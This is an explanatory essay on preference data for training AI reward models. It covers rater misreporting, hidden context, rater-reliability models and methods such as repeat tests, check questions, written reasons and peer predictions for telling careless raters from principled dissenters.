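The reward model would rate the reasoned refusal highest, although 60% of raters prefer help to it. Help would win if the curt refusal were not an option. A's camp could also make help win by falsely ranking the curt refusal above the reasoned one, which would change the averages to 60% for help, 40% for the reasoned refusal and 50% for the curt one. Raters who understand the system therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences, and any model of their values would treat those false choices as sincere.

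Choices also don't show how much an outcome matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less.

Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2. If the 20% instead gain only 2, the average effect is a loss of 0.4. Each user makes the same choice in both cases, so no method can recover the average from choices alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general for comparisons with hidden context.

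In this framework, random error does less harm than disagreement that depends on the content, like E's, which can change how the answers are ranked. If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer, then under mild conditions training still ranks the answers by their average value. Raters who are equally careless about everything therefore shrink the differences in reward between answers without changing their order.

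To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of values for each answer instead of one number. They used an Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labeling which was which. In one version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in value when the model was trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness data. With both combined, the figure fell to 53%. The drop reflected the different standards the raters were applying, but careless raters would lower the figure too.

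Developers can also use the range to make a model more cautious, though this doesn't tell them why the raters disagreed. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Ranking answers by the low end of their range reduced this to 13% in the best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a rater

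If a dataset does record who made each choice, analysts can estimate each rater's reliability along with the qualities of the answers. An early method of this kind is Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, developed for online crowdwork. It gives rater *k* a probability *η*<sub>k</sub> of agreeing with the true preference:

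$$P_k(i \succ j) = \eta_k\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} + (1 - \eta_k)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_j - r_i)}}$$

If *η* is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If *η* is 0.5, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer in every pair, so the rater's choices have no effect on the estimated qualities. If *η* is 0, the model reverses every choice and gives it full weight. Chen and colleagues intended the reversal for raters who are "malicious or poorly informed". They recommend starting the calculation with every *η* at 1, reasoning that most raters are good.

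Having votes reversed is worse for a dissenter than having them removed. If a panel compares only answers about dangerous plans and most raters side with A, E's *η* will fall towards 0, and the model will count E's votes for safety as votes for freedom. If half of the comparisons are about undisputed matters, E's *η* will be near 0.5 and E will have almost no influence.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to reward models for robots in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. They give each rater a trust value that, like *β*, multiplies the difference in reward, and they allow this value to be negative. If enough comparisons overlap between raters, the choices determine the rewards and trust values up to a common scale, a constant and a sign. As with the three-rater formula, determining the sign requires an assumption, here that reliable raters outnumber reversed ones.

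In simulations with three reliable raters and one who favoured the worse option, the method learned the correct direction in all 200 runs. When only one rater was reliable and the other three favoured the worse option, it never did.

Reversing a rater's choices can work well when most raters are reliable. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a target area. With one reversed rater among four, ordinary training almost never succeeded, while the new method succeeded about 85% of the time. A consistently reversed rater can also be more useful than a random one. With 500 comparisons and five raters, replacing one random rater with a reversed one raised a walking robot's score from 263 to 533, and two of the three other replacements also helped.

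The simulated opponents shared one objective with everyone else but tended to report it backwards. Rater E, by contrast, agrees with the majority on most answers and has a different objective on a few. Hosseini and colleagues warn that "inverting a dissenting source could override valid preferences".

Hosseini and colleagues describe two other methods. One, from 2025, avoids the reversal by keeping *β* at zero or above, and lets *β* vary with the context. The other, RE-PO, is a 2026 method for language models that estimates how likely each choice is to be correct and weights it accordingly, much as Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization weights pairs. These methods still estimate a shared reward or a single correct preference, so they can stop a dissenter's votes from counting for the other side but do not represent the dissenter's view.

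Personalised reward models do represent it, by giving each rater or group its own weights. But it is an open question when these weights can be identified from sparse and conflicting comparisons, according to *A Statistical Perspective*.

### Do public datasets say who chose what?

Estimating anything about individual raters requires a record of who made each choice, which MultiPref provides and HelpSteer2 does not. PRISM, which collects people's feedback on answers from many language models, studies the variation between users.

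## What further data can tell a careless rater from a principled one?

Even when a dataset records who chose what, the choices alone rarely show why a rater differs from the rest. For more evidence, a team can ask the same raters a question twice, mix in questions whose answers nobody disputes, ask raters for their reasons, or ask them to predict what others will say. Each method misses some careless raters, and most can also wrongly flag a careful one.

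### Asking the same question twice

Having the same rater judge the same items again separates lasting patterns from passing noise. But *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2023), a review of language-technology research, found that papers rarely report how well raters agree with themselves.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for existing repeats in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people used a 0-to-100 scale to rate how harmful requests to an AI system were. The team compared the scores each person gave to very similar items and called a gap of 15 points or more inconsistent. By this measure, raters were inconsistent on 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

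Neither figure measures how often raters contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 contained the same answer twice. In the rest, the rater scored two different answers to nearly the same request and may have liked one more. An appendix to the paper gives a far higher rate, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold, and doesn't explain the difference.

The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests. The researchers expected a careful rater to find one request more harmful than the other in four of the pairs. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29.2% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while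 suppressing automatic shutdown. Raters on average scored the first wording 15 points higher, so many of them may have seen a real difference between the two, and this rater's gap may not be the serious lapse it looks like.

The cleanest evidence is 44 cases from PRISM in which one person gave the same model's identical answer to an identical request two scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by probable cause:

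| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion to report | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion improvised on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message got 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

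These cases can't show how common each cause is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers also sorted them largely by content, asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a view about the exchange, and so put all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges under "no opinion". But the person who scored "Hello" three ways may have had no opinion or may not have been paying attention.

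### Do consistent raters see more harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored harm 13.2 points higher than the other half, and that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. If these findings hold, unreliable raters make harmful requests look safer than they are.

Neither result uses repeated ratings. The team grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

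$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

A rater who distinguishes a mild privacy question from a serious one gets a higher value than one who scores them the same. Raters who score near the top of the scale have little room to vary, which lowers their value regardless of how they judge. In the invented example below, the strict rater's scores on the theme are the permissive rater's plus 40, capped at 100.

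| Rater | Five prompts on one theme | Five harmless prompts | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 40, 55, 70, 85, 100 | all 0 | 0.35 |
| Strict | 80, 95, 100, 100, 100 | all 0 | 0.03 |

Both raters might repeat their scores exactly next month, yet the strict one looks about 12 times as consistent. Dividing by the rater's overall variance makes the problem worse, because the strict rater's is larger. Ghafouri and colleagues report no check for this ceiling effect. The effect could produce much of the 13.2-point gap and of the −0.65 correlation they found between inconsistency and average harm score. Real repeats of prompts that raters score near the middle of the scale would show whether it does.

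The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, which simulates panels of five, using only the consistent half of the raters flipped the labels of 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent half flipped 11. The two counts add up to 18.7% of the prompts, which may be where the published figure comes from. Since using either half flips some labels, the team would need to compare these results with those from randomly chosen halves to find out how much inconsistency matters.

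Some researchers would say that developers don't need to diagnose responses, because a richer noise model with terms for each rater and item could account for the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a response with no opinion behind it carries no information about values, while an improvised one carries some as long as the wording stays the same, and that treating both as noise loses this distinction. That is sound, but it supports collecting better data as much as it counts against richer models, since a model with separate terms for wording and noise could draw the distinction if the dataset contained repeats and reworded questions to estimate them from. They also argue that the inconsistency leans towards permissive judgements, which ordinary noise models handle badly. This second reply depends on the 13.2-point gap, so it is weak until somebody rules out the ceiling effect.

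### Who fails a repeat test, and who passes

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items to give each rater 15 to 20 repeats, spaced at least 20 items from the originals and preferably in another session. This is inexpensive. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Rewording items is harder to do well, as the reactor requests show. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that 1,000 reworded pairs take two to four hours of skilled work, but that allows at most 14 seconds per pair, which is surely too little.

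Twenty repeats are also too few to judge one person. A rater who tosses a coin reverses about half of their choices, while ordinary raters reverse about a quarter, if the figure that Xu and Jurgens cite is typical. If a team dropped every rater who reversed more than seven of 20 choices, it would keep 13% of the coin-tossers and lose 10% of the ordinary raters. With 40 repeats and a cutoff of more than 14 reversals, it would keep 4% of the coin-tossers and lose 5% of the ordinary raters.

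Showing the two answers in the opposite order the second time also catches careless raters who always click the answer on the left, because they will contradict themselves on every repeat. This check doesn't work for scores, so rater D, who gives everything a 4, still passes.

Careful people can label the same text differently when they repeat a task. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. The boundaries between segments stayed fairly stable, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73, but kappa for the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had designed them. Three AI models that repeated the task reached a kappa of 0.50 to 0.85 on the labels.

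A repeat test would therefore rank a person who pastes in AI answers above this expert. Shvets proposes that when labels are as stable as boundaries, this should be treated as a sign of AI use. The proposal is based on only one reader and three texts, and for one of the myths, a model showed nearly the same gap in stability between boundaries and labels as the expert. The models also repeated the task almost immediately, while the expert waited weeks or months.

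People also change their answers for good reasons. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares the labels that raters gave the same texts before and after a period of rating work, to study how their competence develops. A rater who learned something in between should label some texts differently the second time. Language may matter too. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, cite research suggesting that offensive phrases seem weaker to people in their second language. Repeated items should therefore be in the same language as the originals.

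### Questions with agreed answers

A check question has an answer that any attentive rater should get right, whatever their values. It could pair a correct reply with one that is off topic or merely repeats the user's message. If a team mixes 20 such pairs into the work in random order and requires 16 correct choices, a rater who picks at random, or always clicks on the left, passes 0.6% of the time. An attentive rater who slips on one check in 20 passes 99.7% of the time. If that rater paid attention to only half of the pairs and guessed on the rest, they would pass 32% of the time.

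Check questions show little more than whether a rater pays attention on easy material. A team can test skill with pairs that contain a subtle error in a calculation or a piece of code and have an answer experts agree on. It should keep the results of the two kinds separate, because a rater who passes the easy checks and fails only the hard ones is attentive but lacks skill.

The checks must not involve the value in dispute. If six of the 20 pairs concerned dangerous plans and the key favoured the answer that helps, rater E would get at most 14 right and fail every time. The checks would then reject raters for their values. The people who write the checks may all share A's view, so their agreement with each other isn't enough. They can try the checks on people known to disagree about safety and freedom, and keep only the pairs on which both camps give the same answer.

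Passing attention checks doesn't prove that a rater was careful with the disputed answers, because people may skim the material that bores or upsets them. Ghafouri and colleagues reject inattention as the main explanation of their findings because inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, but they give no figures for this. In any case, a rater can easily pass a few obvious checks and still score "Hello" without looking at it.

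### Asking for reasons

A rater who clicked at random had no reason for the choice, so asking for one may help. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four trained raters decide, for 500 pairs of statements, whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The raters could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, all four judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the raters who had chosen it still accepted their own reason, and as legitimate variation otherwise.

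The first statement in one pair is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second is that they can cost as much as $5. One rater chose "contradiction" because the text mentions cents and not dollars. In the second round, that rater rejected this reason but two of the other three accepted it, so a vote among those three would have kept a label that the rater who chose it had abandoned.

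Raters rejected 11% of their own reasons, and 129 of the 878 labels were errors. Removing the rejected judgements raised agreement only from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, so raters still disagreed much of the time on labels they stood by.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether anyone else could find the errors. They used several methods to rank the labels from most to least doubtful, and compared each ranking with the authors' own verdicts. Average precision summarises the whole ranking as a score, with 100 being perfect.

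| Method | Average precision | Errors among the 100 most doubtful labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | about 15 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46 |
| Number of the four raters who chose the label | 40.8 | 42 |
| Other raters' verdicts on the reasons | 46.5 | 47 |

Using a small model's training record to break ties in the vote counts did slightly better, at 50.4. But even among the 100 labels whose reasons the other raters liked least, somebody still stood by 53. Deleting those 100 would have removed more legitimate variation than error.

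Reasons can also help separate a mistaken rater from a dissenter, which repeats and checks can't do. A person who believes that antibiotics cure colds will stand by that reason a month later, but others can look up the claim. If E writes that answer 5 leaves out a serious risk, a climber can check this, but there is no fact to check if E writes that an assistant should not help people risk their lives. A can accept that this second reason supports E's choice without agreeing with it, as long as the team asks whether the reason makes sense and not whether the choice is right.

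### What a reason is worth

The two rounds took each of the four raters about 41 hours, or about 20 minutes of paid work in total per pair of statements. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the raters with language models that write reasons for each label and then judge them. Removing the errors the models found improved later training more than removing the errors people found. This may be a good way to find labels that nobody could defend, but a reason written by a model can't show why a particular rater chose the label.

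It also shows that a fluent reason is weak evidence of careful rating. The four models in EVADE gave reasons for nearly all three labels on every pair, while the human raters together had defended an average of 1.76. A careless rater with a chatbot can therefore justify almost any choice. Shvets cites a study in which an estimated 33–46% of crowd workers used language models for a writing task. The second round offers some protection because a rater who never read the reason may not recognise or accept it, but this protection is lost if the chatbot does that round too.

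Do the reasons show that raters had different truths? Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the second round of VariErr to find out. Their model splits the variation in whether one rater accepts another's label into four parts:

| Source of variation | Variance (squared log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Who is judging | 1.16 |
| The pair of statements | 0.94 |
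| The particular combination of judge and author | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one. The table gives that conclusion only modest support. The largest part means that some of the four raters accept more labels than others, which ordinary leniency would also produce. The combination of judge and author is closer to what we would expect from shared points of view, and it is about a quarter as large as the effect of the statements. Chew and colleagues warn that two people may keep accepting each other's labels because they use the same faulty shortcut. They recommend having more raters judge the same items, and having them do so more than once.

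### Predicting the other raters

A team can ask raters to predict, along with each choice, what percentage of raters will prefer the first answer. These predictions can help tell principled dissenters from careless raters, because dissenters often know they are in the minority, while someone who hasn't read the answers has no idea how others will choose.

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed using such predictions to reward people for honest answers, a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Prelec and colleagues later used them to find correct answers that most people miss. Their rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, if 60% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the average prediction is that 75% will, then "no" gets 40% instead of the predicted 25%. The rule selects "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.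 The rule works because those who know the answer also know that many others will get it wrong.

McCoy and Prelec (2017) formalized the idea in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*. In their model, each person receives a private signal about the truth and uses it both to answer and to predict how others will answer. In one example, 80% of people receive signal *a* if the truth is A, and 70% receive it if the truth is B. If both truths are equally likely beforehand, most people will answer A either way. But by Bayes' rule they expect about 75% of people to answer A, so an actual share of 70% points to B. Over several questions, the model also estimates each person's expertise. McCoy and Prelec tested it on seven studies, on topics ranging from art prices to skin lesions.

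The model assumes that each question has one true answer, so it shouldn't be used to decide between answers 5 and 6. If 40% of raters preferred the refusal and the panel had predicted 30%, the refusal would count as correct under the rule, even though the gap shows only that E's view is more common than the panel expected.

The predictions can still test whether a rater is paying attention. In an invented example, the shares of raters who prefer the first answer in five pairs are 90%, 75%, 60%, 40% and 20%. E predicts 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 30%, which is off by 7 points on average. A careless rater who always enters 50% is off by 23 points on average. E can make these predictions even while choosing the less popular answer in every pair.

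A careful rater's predictions may still be inaccurate, because people tend to expect others to agree with them. McCoy and Prelec describe a study that asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half agreed. Those who agreed predicted that 61% of other students would too, while those who refused predicted 30%. Whether a rater's predictions rise and fall with the real shares is therefore a better test than how close they come. Adding a prediction takes a few seconds per question. The method still misses anyone who gets both the choice and the prediction from a chatbot, and it can wrongly classify a dissenter as careless if they know little about people outside their own community.

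### Raters who answer a different question

A rater who takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive, when the others take it to mean informative, passes every consistency test. They repeat their choices, get the checks right and stand by their reasons. Differences in interpretation can also go unnoticed when raters agree. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) used raters' written reasons to show that, in about 13% of the data, raters understood the text differently and chose the same label.

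Analysts can detect that a rater favours warm answers by estimating differential rater functioning, but the estimate would be the same whether the rater misunderstood the question or understood it and values warmth more. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria. These interviews are part of their most thorough package of checks, which adds at least 50% to the cost of data collection.

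A few narrower questions may provide much of the evidence needed. When two raters disagree about which answer is more helpful, the team can ask both of them which answer is more informative and which is kinder. If they agree on both, they see the same qualities and must be combining them differently. The team can then define "helpful" and repeat the original question. If the disagreement disappears, the wording may have caused it, but a dissenter might also be following the new instruction. The team can therefore also ask "Which answer should the assistant give?", because the definition doesn't determine the reply. Raters who still differ on that question probably hold different values.

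### Four kinds of rater and a minimal design

The table shows what to expect from each kind of rater when the questions are choices between two answers.

| Rater | Repeats with the order swapped | Easy checks | Reasons, judged again later | Predictions of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Reverses about half, or all if always clicking one side | About half right | Often don't fit the choice, unless a chatbot wrote them | Don't follow the real shares |
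| Miscalibrated | Mostly steady | Right | Stands by them, and others accept them | Follow the real shares |
| Unskilled | Unsteady on hard pairs, but steady if a misconception is to blame | Right on easy pairs, wrong on hard ones | Contain factual mistakes | Follow the real shares on easy pairs |
| Principled dissenter | Mostly steady | Right, unless the checks contain the disputed value | Stands by them, and they contain no factual mistake | Follow the real shares, but may lean towards the rater's own view |

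A minimal design might use 50 raters who each make 400 comparisons. If 10% of the population holds a particular view, a random panel of that size has a 97% chance of including at least two people who hold it. The times below assume one minute per comparison, 15 seconds per prediction, and the VariErr raters' pace for writing and judging reasons.

| Addition, per rater | Use | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
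| 20 easy checks that both camps answer alike | Remove raters with fewer than 16 right | 20 min |
| 40 repeats in a later session, with the order swapped | Review raters with 15 or more reversals | 40 min |
| Reasons for 10 disputed pairs | Look for factual mistakes and for different readings of the question | 32 min |
| A month later, verdicts on those 10 reasons and 30 by other raters | Find the choices that raters no longer stand by | 19 min |
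| Predictions for 20 disputed pairs | See whether they follow the real shares | 5 min |

This adds just under two hours to less than seven, or about 29%. The 20 disputed pairs should be among the 400 ordinary comparisons, and every rater should see them, which also makes it possible to compare raters across the panel. A rater choosing at random would take the same side in at least 16 of the 20 only about 1% of the time. A rater who does so, passes the checks and seldom reverses a choice is not answering at random. The rater's reasons and answers to the narrower questions can then help show whether the choices come from a mistake, a misreading or a value.

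The team shouldn't disqualify a rater for many reversals alone, given how Shvets's expert performed. It should also set its cut-offs and remove the raters who fail the easy checks before anyone looks at the votes on the disputed pairs.
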